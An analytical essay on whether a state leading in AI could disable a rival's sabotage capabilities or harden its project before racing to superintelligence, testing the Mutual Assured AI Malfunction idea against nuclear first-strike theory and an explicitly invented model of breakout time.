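# Would a leading AI state disable its rival's means of sabotage before racing ahead?

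## Sabotage as a deterrent, and two ways to escape it

Sabotage deterrence is the idea that a state will hold back from racing to build overwhelmingly powerful AI if it expects a rival to wreck the attempt. Strategists mostly discuss the United States and China, but the logic also applies to other rivals. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

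Critics have mostly asked whether states could see a rival's progress clearly enough, and whether they would dare to attack. Another difficulty is that the state that is ahead (the leader) might protect itself from sabotage before racing. It might destroy the means of sabotage that its rival (the slower state) relies on to stop it, or put its own project where those means cannot reach.

### Why a rival would fear a dash

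Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. It would come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The paper suggests that superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

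The path that worries strategists most is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the engineering and experiments that produce better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. In a 2023 survey of experts that they cite, more than half of participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These forecasts are opinions about an event nobody has seen, and sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

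The faster the leader progresses, the more a small lead matters to its rival. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, an essay by Wildeford and Delaney, two analysts linked to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. A rival can tolerate that gap at the ordinary pace of progress. But if automated research made the leader ten times faster, the leader would make five years of ordinary progress in six months.

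A gap like that might give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival can effectively resist. Against a nuclear power, the leader would need some way to counter its rival's nuclear weapons, and whether it could do so is the most contested part of the argument. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, has similar doubts, because states can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still invite retaliation. In *Promoting Stability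 on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would offer anyone absolute hegemony.

These are good reasons to doubt that the advantage would arrive, but they do less to remove the fear of it, and that fear is enough to make sabotage tempting. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He also thinks American promises would not settle the matter, because the international pressure that normally makes states keep their word would have little effect on a state that no longer had any equals.

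### Breakout time, and the time a rival needs

A dash is an attempt, open or secret, to reach decisive AI capability before rivals can respond. Whether anyone can stop a dash depends heavily on how long it takes. Arms controllers measure the nuclear equivalent as breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It doesn't include the additional time needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon. Other governments watch breakout time because it is roughly how long they would have to notice and act.

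*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) extends the term "breakout time" to AI, defining it as the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond permitted levels of AI capability. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. In a race without agreed limits, a state's breakout time instead runs from the start of its dash until it reaches decisive capability.

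The rival's detection and response time is how long it needs to notice the dash and begin sabotage. The threat can work only if this time is shorter than breakout time by enough for the sabotage to take effect. If a dash takes nine months, and the rival needs four months to notice it and two more to mount an attack, three months remain for the sabotage to work. If the dash takes only five months, the same rival acts a month too late, even with all its weapons intact.

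Nobody knows how long a dash to superintelligence would take or how soon rivals would notice it. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), takes seriously the possibility that fully automated AI research would move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, say most projections have the passage from fully automated research to superintelligence taking months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. Both sides are forecasting a process without precedent, and even a slow dash can succeed if the rival notices it late. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats this as MAIM's central weakness, arguing that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Huge training runs in huge data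 centres are relatively easy to spot, but Barnett and Scher warn that if a dangerous advance took only a little further training of an existing model, other countries might get no early warning.

### What MAIM claims

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a prediction and a recommendation, which several critics say are hard to tell apart. They predict that states will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, a rival's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because the rival could dominate them if it kept control of its AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They expect this threat to deter every state from trying, which makes MAIM the default condition, with no need for a treaty to create it. They recommend that governments preserve this mutual vulnerability and make it more stable by telling each other which projects they would attack and by opening data centres to inspection.

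The prediction relies on AI development being currently vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point to data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, lax security at most AI companies, and chip supply chains so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. States have also sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before. Barnett and Scher list Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's.

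Some formal support comes from Root (2026), whose RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as two players in a game. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, yet in the simplest version of the game the dominant outcome is that both sides sabotage each other. This agrees with MAIM about the pull towards sabotage but is gloomier, because MAIM's proponents hope that the threat alone will usually be enough. Delaney is more doubtful that the prediction will come true. He puts the probability at about 25 per cent by multiplying three personal credences: 70 per cent that China would expect disempowerment, 60 per cent that it would then delay American AI development by at least six months through attacks, and 60 per cent that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The estimate is no firmer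 than those credences, but it shows how many conditions must hold.

The threat takes the form of an escalation ladder, running from mild steps to severe ones. A state begins with espionage, to learn how far its rival has got. It then moves to covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. The next steps are overt cyberattacks on the project, physical strikes on data centres and their supporting infrastructure, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unconnected with AI. Escalating gradually gives the leader chances to back down, and it suits a saboteur who cannot tell in advance how much force will be enough. Delaney adds other steps to the paper's ladder, including assassinations of leading researchers and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would burn out electronics across a continent. He thinks each step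 is less likely than the one below it.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence theory distinguishes two ways of discouraging an act. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would probably not succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens penalties, such as economic sanctions, that would leave the aggressor worse off even if the act succeeded.

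MAIM relies mainly on denial. Corrupting a training run or destroying a data centre hurts the leader by stopping what it is trying to do. The threat becomes mainly one of punishment only at the top of the escalation ladder, where the slower state threatens assets unconnected with AI. A threat of denial deters the leader only as far as the leader expects sabotage to work. If the leader thinks sabotage will probably fail, the threat deters it only through the risk of a wider war.

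Abecassis doubts that sabotage has a high chance of working even against an unprepared leader. In the MIRI essay he notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he knows of, American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but he has yet to see sabotage halt one. He concedes that the sample is limited, and a war game also reflects the assumptions of the people who run it. Still, if sabotage only causes delay, a leader that believes it can achieve world dominance may accept the delay. To deter such a leader, the slower state would have to rely on the threat of punishment, which he considers more dangerous because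 it escalates more easily.

Hendrycks and Khoja think this sets the bar too high. They argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway, because the threat of sabotage pushes it towards less risky methods and forces it to spend on defence what it could have spent on research. They also doubt that a state expecting sabotage would race at all. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it assumes that the slower state keeps the ability to carry it out.

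### The objection

The argument that a leader could escape sabotage deterrence goes like this:

1. The threat of sabotage deters the leader only to the extent that the leader expects sabotage to succeed.
2. Sabotage can succeed only if the slower state's means of sabotage are working during the dash and can reach the project.
3. Before the dash, the leader can attack those means, or it can harden the project, which means making it harder to sabotage through security, burial, dispersal or concealment.
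4. If either measure works well enough, for long enough, the expectation of successful sabotage collapses and the leader can dash.

The argument is conditional and does not settle whether any real state could disarm its rival or shelter its project to the degree required, or what doing so would cost. But the protection has to last only for the breakout time.

Arden and Corvia are two invented countries. Arden leads in AI and Corvia is behind. Over one weekend, Arden's cyber forces wipe the servers through which Corvia's hackers reach Arden's AI companies and power grid, and its police arrest a dozen Corvian agents they have watched for a year. On Monday, Arden turns all its chips over to automated AI research. Corvia knows at once that something is happening, but it needs six months to rebuild its access, and Arden's dash ahead takes four. Corvia also has missiles, so for the plan to work,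 Arden must either have a way to counter them or be confident that Corvia will not dare to fire them.

Now suppose Arden leaves Corvia's forces alone. It spends three years moving its chips into tunnels with their own power supply, cuts the site off from outside networks and admits only vetted staff. Corvia's hackers find no way in, and its missiles cannot penetrate deep enough to reach the chips. When the dash begins, Corvia may know all about it but be unable to stop it without widening the conflict.

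Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to accepting MAIM in which the United States would harden its AI projects, make its progress difficult to assess and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. Mazarr also recommends concealing, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure, but he wants both countries to feel safe enough that neither considers striking first. Because the same measures could serve either plan, a rival might struggle to judge a state's intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which hardened its project while refusing talks and inspection would confirm its hostile intentions, and that others could then justifiably consider stronger measures. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote the *Triple Risk* paper, worry that if AI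 projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they expect to be dangerously unstable.

The leader might even escape deterrence without planning to. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that each act of sabotage uses up a method, as the victim learns to defend against it, until the rival has none left.

Much less has been written about attacking first. None of the critics discussed here proposes that the leader strike the slower state's sabotage forces and then race ahead. The idea is an inference from nuclear strategy, where planners have long worried that one side might destroy the other's missiles before they could be launched. Wildeford and Delaney come close to it when they say that a state may be unable to ensure that its ability to retaliate survives an AI-enabled first strike.

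In a disarming attack, the leader strikes the slower state's cyber access, agents, missiles and anything else it could use to sabotage the leader's AI project. This is easy to confuse with two other strategies. MAIM also involves going first, and its defenders call it pre-emption, but there the slower state attacks the leader's AI project. Mazarr observes that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone hits it could block the other side's attack, but that state has already won the race and is using superintelligence to protect itself. A disarming attack happens before the leader races ahead, using ordinary weapons and whatever AI the leader has at the time.

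Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge MAIM by whether each side has a second-strike capability, meaning forces that survive a first strike and can still hit back. Nuclear deterrence requires this capability because it works through retaliation, whereas MAIM, they say, works through pre-emption. They are right that a saboteur need not be able to retaliate after an attack on itself, but it does need working sabotage tools when the dash begins. If the leader destroyed those tools the week before, the slower state cannot pre-empt anything until it has rebuilt them.

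## How nuclear first-strike reasoning works, and how far it fits sabotage

In nuclear planning, counterforce means attacking an opponent's weapons rather than its cities or economy. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command, summed up the idea in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*: "Find his force, and dis-enable it or denude it." The aim is damage limitation, since a missile destroyed in its silo cannot hit the attacker's cities. Counterforce works best at the start of a war, before the opponent has launched its missiles.

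The main alternative is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side has enough weapons to destroy the other's cities and industry even after a surprise attack. MAD gives neither side a reason to strike first, as long as enough weapons on each side would survive. Strategists have debated since the 1950s whether they would, and much of the argument that a leading AI state might disarm its rival comes from that debate.

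### Why a vulnerable deterrent invites attack

A state deters a nuclear attack with the weapons it would have left afterwards. Wohlstetter (1958), a strategist at RAND, argued this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, at a time when many Western commentators thought that two nuclear-armed states would deter each other automatically. One journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete American bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, any one of them would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack.

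He also estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and that one enemy missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it on the ground. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. An opponent that fears such a force has a strong reason to destroy it and can do so cheaply.

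Saboteurs could be in the same position. In the example of Arden and Corvia, Arden wipes Corvia's servers in a weekend, and Corvia loses access it may have spent years building.

Wohlstetter set six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear, and surviving the attack is only one of them. The force must also be safe and affordable to run in peacetime. After an attack, its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and get the order out. Its weapons must then reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy targets that may be sheltered or dispersed.

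The list needs little change for sabotage. Corvia has to keep its access to Arden's networks for years without being caught, and keep some of it through Arden's attack. Its leaders have to agree to act. Its hackers then have to reach the AI project, get past the people guarding it, and do more damage than Arden can repair from backups and spare chips. If Corvia had an independent 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each of these six steps, it would succeed at all of them only about 26 per cent of the time. If Arden's attack halved the chance that some access survived it, this would fall to 13 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why Arden might not need to destroy all of Corvia's means of sabotage.

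Wohlstetter thought a state might strike first even if some of its rival's weapons would survive to retaliate. "Deterrence is a matter of comparative risks," he wrote. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered well, and in a bad enough crisis its leaders might judge that not striking was the greater danger. This part of his argument fits AI best, because Arden would compare a disarming attack with whatever it expected if it held back, which might include Corvia getting to superintelligence first.

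### The fear of going second

Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, asked how two sides that both want peace could end up at war. In "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagines a householder with a gun who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling asked whether a small temptation on each side to strike first could grow into a large one in this way. He thought a strong motive for striking first in a nuclear war would be "the fear of being a poor second for not going first".

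A state can therefore benefit when its enemy's weapons are safe, since an enemy that doesn't fear losing its weapons has less reason to use them early. By the same logic, Arden should want Corvia's saboteurs to feel secure, because saboteurs who expect to lose their access next month have a reason to use it now. That advice suits Arden if it wants to avoid a fight, but if it intends to dash, it needs the saboteurs out of action, and Schelling's reasoning gives it no reason to leave them alone.

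Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND, tried to measure the incentive to strike first. He and David Thaler published the method in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), and his RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), explains how he developed it. Traditional deterrence theory compared the loss from starting a war with the loss from peace, which is zero. Kent thought that leaders in a crisis would instead compare the loss from going first with the loss from going second, multiplied by the chance that the enemy would attack.

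First-strike stability, in this work, depends only on the forces themselves. Panic, bad information and misread intentions can also turn a crisis into a war, but Kent didn't think anyone could quantify those. For each side, the cost of a nuclear exchange is:

C = D_A + λ(1 − D_B)

D_A is the share of side A's people, industry and other valued assets that A loses, and D_B is the same share for side B. The second term counts the damage A failed to inflict, weighted by λ, which Kent set at 0.3. If each side loses 70 per cent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79.

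The stability index combines four of these costs, for each superpower going first (1) and second (2):

Index = (C1 US ÷ C2 US) × (C1 Soviet ÷ C2 Soviet)

If going first is no better than going second, both ratios are 1 and so is the index. If either side could avoid all cost by going first, the index is 0.

Suppose two equal states have vulnerable forces, so that whichever strikes first loses 40 per cent of what it values and destroys 80 per cent of what the other values. With a weight of 0.3 on what the other state keeps, the weighted loss is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.46 for going first and 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.98 for going second. The ratio of the first loss to the second is about 0.47 for each state, and the index, which is the product of the two ratios, is 0.22. If both states' forces would mostly survive a first strike, so that the first striker loses 70 per cent and destroys 75 per cent,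 the weighted loss is 0.775 for going first and 0.84 for going second. The ratios rise to 0.92 and the index to 0.85.

If a state loses nothing by waiting unless the enemy attacks, each ratio is also the probability of enemy attack above which striking first is the better choice. A state with the vulnerable forces should strike if it thinks an attack is 50 per cent likely, while one with the survivable forces should wait unless it is more than 92 per cent sure of an attack.

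The method gave some results that arms controllers disliked. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found that cutting the number of weapons does little for stability and can even harm it, because the types of weapon and how they are based matter more than the total. Kent also reports that the team found, but decided not to emphasise, that some kinds of cheating on arms agreements would be stabilising. If each side knew that the other had extra missiles but not where they were, neither could expect to destroy them all. By the same logic, ten hidden routes into Arden's networks would protect Corvia better than a hundred that Arden has mapped.

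### Half-built defences and ragged retaliation

Kent's work on missile defence bears more closely on the objection than the basic index does. In one worked case, each superpower can shoot down 3,800 incoming warheads. If the United States strikes first with its 1,500 warheads suited to destroying silos, Soviet defences stop them all, and 3,200 of the 7,000 warheads the Soviet Union launches in reply get through. If the Soviet Union strikes first, 1,200 of its 5,000 such warheads get through and destroy enough missiles that the United States can launch only 3,800 warheads in reply, all of which Soviet defences stop.

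Kent calls this conditional survival. The Soviet defences are too weak to stop a full American attack but strong enough to stop the American forces left after a Soviet first strike, so the Soviet Union survives only if it goes first. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide missile defences would generally erode stability if either superpower built them in competition with the other's missiles. Stability was worst at intermediate levels of defence. When Kent showed a chart of this to an official of the American missile defence programme, the official pointed near the lowest point and said that this was where they wanted to be.

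Nobody seems to have applied this result to AI sabotage, though it applies naturally. Kent's case suggests that disabling a rival's means of sabotage and hardening one's own project work better together than apart. Suppose Corvia can mount twenty serious attempts at sabotage and Arden's project can withstand eight. If Arden only hardens its project, twelve attempts succeed. If it also disables twelve of the twenty beforehand, the remaining eight all fail. A leader may therefore have the most reason to attack when its project is partly hardened. If the project is exposed, a few surviving saboteurs could still ruin it, and if it is very well protected, the leader has no need to disarm anybody. Real sabotage attempts don't subtract as neatly as warheads, since one clever intrusion may do as much damage as fifty clumsy ones, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

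The index measures only the difference between going first and going second, so it stays high when one side has excellent defences and the other has none, because the undefended side suffers terribly either way. A world in which Corvia could do nothing to Arden's AI project could also look stable by this measure, though Corvia would have no deterrent left.

Kent's formula also has no term for winning. The best a state can do is reduce its costs to zero, which makes sense for nuclear war. But a leader that disarms its rival and then races ahead is after something it values, perhaps a decisive strategic advantage, and might accept considerable losses to get it.

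### Does an advantage in going first lead to attack?

A state can have a large advantage in striking first and still not strike. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) used game theory to identify four general conditions that together guarantee that nobody attacks in a crisis, even when going first brings an advantage. He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, which are only one of several interacting factors.

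Suppose neither state will strike unless it thinks the other is more likely than not to strike first. If they agree about the odds, they can't both think so, because the two chances can't add up to more than 100 per cent. At least one of them will therefore hold fire, and if the other realises this, it has nothing to pre-empt and will hold fire too. This reasoning rules out an attack in the example with survivable forces, where the threshold was 92 per cent, but not in the example with vulnerable forces, where it was 47 per cent.

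This is reassuring about wars that start from fear, but much less so about a leader that wants to race ahead. Arden expects sabotage because of its own plan to race ahead, and it could remove the danger at any time by dropping that plan. If it has decided not to, the chance of an attack from Corvia is high, and mutual reassurance won't lower it.

Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, also uses game theory and offers another reason for states to build counterforce weapons they don't expect to use. In the strategies he models, the weapons convince a state's opponent that it might attack as a last resort, even though they don't let it attack with confidence. A leading AI state could use its ability to disable saboteurs in the same way. If Corvia knows that Arden could disable most of its hackers, Arden gains bargaining power without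 attacking, because Corvia has to take more seriously the possibility that Arden will continue its AI project in a crisis instead of backing down.

Leaders may not calculate this way at all, however. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, argues that reasons to strike first come more from desperation and fatalism than from calculation. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) adds that crises differ in how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and in how far leaders can control escalation. These differences may explain why studies disagree about whether nuclear weapons affect the outcome of crises.

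*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a formal model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, presumably because both sides fear where it would lead. If that is right, a state might be more willing to attack its rival's hackers or agents when the nuclear balance is very secure. The model concerns nuclear and conventional forces, so extending it to sabotage is a guess, but it suggests that nuclear stability won't automatically protect the slower state's other weapons.

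### Whether counterforce works now

All this matters more if a disarming attack could succeed. For most of the Cold War, analysts thought a nuclear one would fail. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press challenged this view in *The End of MAD?* (2006). They modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces, which had shrunk and were often not on alert, and found that it stood a good chance of destroying them all. They made a more general case in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They argued that nuclear forces had survived by being hardened or hidden, but that accurate missiles had made hardening less effective and better sensors were making forces easier to find.

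Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter examined the case closest to the AI rivalry in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016). They advised the United States against trying to keep the ability to limit damage from China's nuclear forces. China was modernising its forces and could be expected to keep protecting them, so the effort would probably achieve little, while adding to the pressure to escalate in a crisis and damaging relations between the two countries.

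The two sides disagree less than it might seem, because Lieber and Press mostly ask what an attacker could destroy at a given moment, while Glaser and Fetter ask what happens once the other side responds. A state with years to react can build more launchers and hide them better. But a leading state planning an AI dash would care about the forces its rival has during a period of months, so the first question matters more to it than to a country choosing a nuclear strategy for decades.

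At least some governments are willing to consider disarming attacks. Boyd (2016), in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that the United States configures its nuclear forces for pre-emptive counterforce strikes, which implies at least some tolerance for the retaliation that might follow. He finds this hard to reconcile with how strongly American leaders want to avoid even a single act of nuclear terrorism.

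### Seven features of nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think make nuclear deterrence work. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them and are uncertain whether it has the other three.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Does MAIM share it? |
|---|---|
| A clear red line: the launch of nuclear weapons | No. AI advances gradually, and no single step clearly calls for a response |
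| The victim can see an attack coming | No. States may hide or disperse AI projects, and rivals may misjudge what a project can do |
| The victim knows who attacked | No. Advanced AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Uncertain. Nobody knows what AI-enabled attacks could do |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain. The victim could rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere |
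| The weapons do not slip out of human control | Uncertain. Advanced AI might |
| Both sides understand all this | Not yet |

Some of these features matter more than others to a leader thinking about disarming its rival. Loss of control over AI is a reason to fear the dash, but it doesn't help Arden judge whether it can stop Corvia's saboteurs. The objection depends on two of the uncertain features, whether the means of sabotage would survive and whether they would succeed.

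Wildeford and Delaney worry that the leader could move towards superintelligence in steps too small to provoke a response. The missing red line may also let it disarm its rival gradually. Arden's companies fix a security flaw, its police arrest two agents, and its government persuades an ally to close a server farm. Corvia would expect ordinary security work like this in any year, and might find it hard to identify when these actions added up to an attack. Nuclear counterforce has no equivalent, since nobody can destroy a missile field gradually without the owner recognising the attack.

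### Does pre-emption avoid the problem?

Hendrycks and Khoja think the whole comparison is misleading. They say that the parallel with MAD was a teaching aid and that the case for MAIM rests on features of AI itself. They add that MAD has lasted even though reality has strained its assumptions in several ways. They argue that MAIM doesn't need retaliation, because it works through pre-emption, or attribution, because the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if no one ever learns who did it.

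This is a good answer to the claim that MAIM fails because it isn't MAD. The point about attribution seems right, but the point about retaliation holds only if the slower state moves first. Once Arden has attacked Corvia's servers and agents, anything Corvia does to Arden's project is literally a second strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme. The United States was far stronger than Iran, which had no realistic way to destroy American bombers and cyber forces beforehand. But with AI, the state that needs to pre-empt is the one that is behind. Its target may be able to attack its means of pre-emption, and may have better AI to do it with.

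In one respect, sabotage forces have a harder job than nuclear forces, because sabotage is useful only within the breakout time. Nuclear retaliation has no such deadline, since a missile submarine that survives the first day of a war can fire a month later and do just as much damage.

Defenders of MAIM could reply that the slower state can treat the disarming attack itself as the red line. Corvia might not be able to tell when Arden's research has gone too far, but it would probably notice if half its access vanished in a weekend, and it could immediately use the other half against Arden's data centres. A sudden attack would then give Corvia the clear signal that MAIM otherwise lacks. This is a serious problem for Arden, but it helps Corvia only if enough of its access survives to matter, and it does little against the slow version of the attack.

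### Where the comparison breaks down

The nuclear literature assumes that a single successful retaliation is enough to make an attack a disaster. Whether that holds for sabotage depends on how much damage each success does. If one attack could ruin Arden's project for good, say by destroying chips that it can't replace in time, Corvia needs only one of its means of sabotage to survive. Suppose that after Arden's disarming attack Corvia still has a 10 per cent chance each month of a successful sabotage. Over a nine-month dash, the chance of at least one success is about 61 per cent, so a disarming attack that looked thorough would more likely than not have failed. But if each success only sets Arden back a month, the expected delay is less than one month, which Arden could tolerate.

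Cyber access is also harder to count than nuclear weapons. Kent could list American and Soviet missiles, bombers and submarines and calculate what would survive a first strike, starting with the targets most valuable to an attacker, such as submarines in port, and ending with submarines on patrol. Nobody can do this for cyber access, because a state doesn't know how many intrusions it has missed. This should make Arden cautious, since it can never be sure that it has removed them all.

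The uncertainty hurts Corvia too. A state can parade its missiles, but if it reveals a hidden route into a rival's network, the rival will close it. So Arden may underestimate Corvia and attack when it shouldn't. Wohlstetter warned against a related mistake, assuming that whatever makes the defender uncertain also makes the attacker uncertain. A defender that doesn't know how accurate the enemy's missiles are has no reason to think the enemy doesn't know either. Corvia might likewise feel safe because good hackers are hard to locate, even though Arden has been reading its hackers' messages for a year.

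The two cases differ most in what happens when a disarming attack fails. A nuclear attacker that misses a few dozen warheads may lose a few dozen cities, so even a 95 per cent success rate has never looked attractive. A state that leaves its rival a few ways to sabotage its AI project may lose a training run. If that were the only loss, leaders could accept far worse odds than any nuclear planner would, and the absence of disarming nuclear strikes since 1945 would be weak evidence about whether states would refrain from attacking a rival's means of sabotage.

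But a state that attacks a nuclear-armed rival may also risk nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they give this as a reason for China to hesitate before sabotaging an American AI project. So a leader might be able to deter sabotage without disabling anything. The slower state could make the same threat about an attack on its own networks or missiles. Whether the leader would believe it probably depends on the target, since a nuclear response is plausible after the bombing of missile bases but hard to imagine after the arrest of a dozen spies.

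## When disarming the rival first would pay

A disarming attack gives the leader time but risks war, so its appeal depends on how much time the leader needs. If Arden could finish its dash before Corvia noticed, it would have no reason to attack Corvia's hackers. If the dash would take three years, Corvia would rebuild its forces long before the end and could sabotage the project then. An attack can therefore make a decisive difference only for a dash of intermediate length.

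A small model shows roughly where. It is an invented illustration with invented numbers, and it doesn't come from the published literature.

### A model of the dash

Arden chooses between dashing and holding back, and holding back is worth zero. The choice depends on six quantities, with times in months:

- B is the breakout time, which varies in what follows.
- R is Corvia's detection and response time, set at 2.
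- G is Corvia's regeneration time after a disarming attack, set at 6.
- τ (tau) is the average time that sabotage takes to succeed once it has begun, set at 3.
- V is what Arden gains from a successful dash, set at 100.
- L is what Arden loses if sabotage stops the dash, set at 40.

Sabotage begins R months into the dash. From then on Corvia has the same chance of success every month, which is about 28 per cent with these numbers. If B is longer than R, the chance that sabotage stops the dash is

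1 − exp(−(B − R)/τ)

where exp(x) means the number e, roughly 2.718, raised to the power x. If B is shorter than R, the chance is zero, because Arden finishes before the sabotage starts. Three months of sabotage stop the dash 63 per cent of the time, and six months stop it 86 per cent of the time.

If Arden has a chance p of getting through, it can expect pV − (1 − p)L from the dash. This is positive when p is above L/(V + L), which is 40/140 or about 29 per cent. The prize is big enough that Arden would accept odds of worse than one in three. Its chance of getting through falls as the sabotage goes on, and it reaches 29 per cent after

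E* = τ ln((V + L)/L)

months of sabotage, where ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of exp. Here E* is 3 × ln 3.5, or about 3.8 months. So the threat of sabotage deters the dash only if B is longer than R + E*, which is about 5.8 months.

If Arden completely disarms Corvia on the day the dash begins, sabotage can't start until Corvia has rebuilt its forces, so G replaces R. The threat of sabotage then deters only dashes longer than G + E*, about 9.8 months.

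### The window for a disarming attack

With these numbers, disarming defeats deterrence only if the breakout time is between about 5.8 and 9.8 months. Nothing deters a shorter dash anyway, and a longer one isn't worth attempting even after a perfect attack, because Corvia's forces recover in time to stop it.

| Breakout time (months) | Chance of success without an attack | Chance of success after a disarming attack | Highest chance of war Arden should accept |
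|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | 100% | 17% |
| 5 | 37% | 100% | 22% |
| 6 | 26% | 100% | 25% |
| 7 | 19% | 72% | 17% |
| 8 | 14% | 51% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 37% | 4% |
| 10 | 7% | 26% | None |

In the last column, the attack is assumed to always work but may start a war, in which case Arden would lose 300 and the dash would end. At a breakout time of six months, a successful attack removes the danger of sabotage, so Arden gains 100 if no war follows. Arden's expected gain is 100(1 − q) − 300q, where q is the chance of war, and this is positive if q is below 25 per cent. If the attack works only half the time, and Arden calls off the dash without loss when it fails, the limit drops to about 14 per cent.

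The table also shows that Arden might attack even when it isn't deterred from racing ahead. It would already try a five-month dash with a 37 per cent chance of success, but a disarming attack would make success certain, and Arden should accept up to a 22 per cent chance of war for that. The attack is most tempting for dashes of about six months, and the temptation fades quickly for longer ones.

The window is always G − R months wide, which is four months here. Changing the prize, the loss or the effectiveness of sabotage moves the window but doesn't change its width. If Corvia could rebuild in three months instead of six, the window would shrink to one month. The objection therefore depends heavily on regeneration time, and the six-month figure is only a guess.

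Raising the prize, V, from 100 to 1,000 only doubles the longest dash Arden would try without attacking anyone, from 5.8 months to 11.8, because each extra month of sabotage multiplies the odds against Arden. It also raises the risk of war Arden would accept for a six-month dash from 25 per cent to 59 per cent. Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, says that MAIM's proponents present the stakes as total, ranging from permanent dominance to subjugation or extinction. A government that believed this might take risks that outsiders would consider mad.

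The loss from war could also be larger. With the prize back at 100, if the war were nuclear and the loss were 3,000, Arden should attack only if the chance of war were below about 3 per cent. These figures don't predict what a real state would do, but they suggest that Arden's decision would depend more on whether Corvia might respond with nuclear weapons than on how skilful Arden's hackers were.

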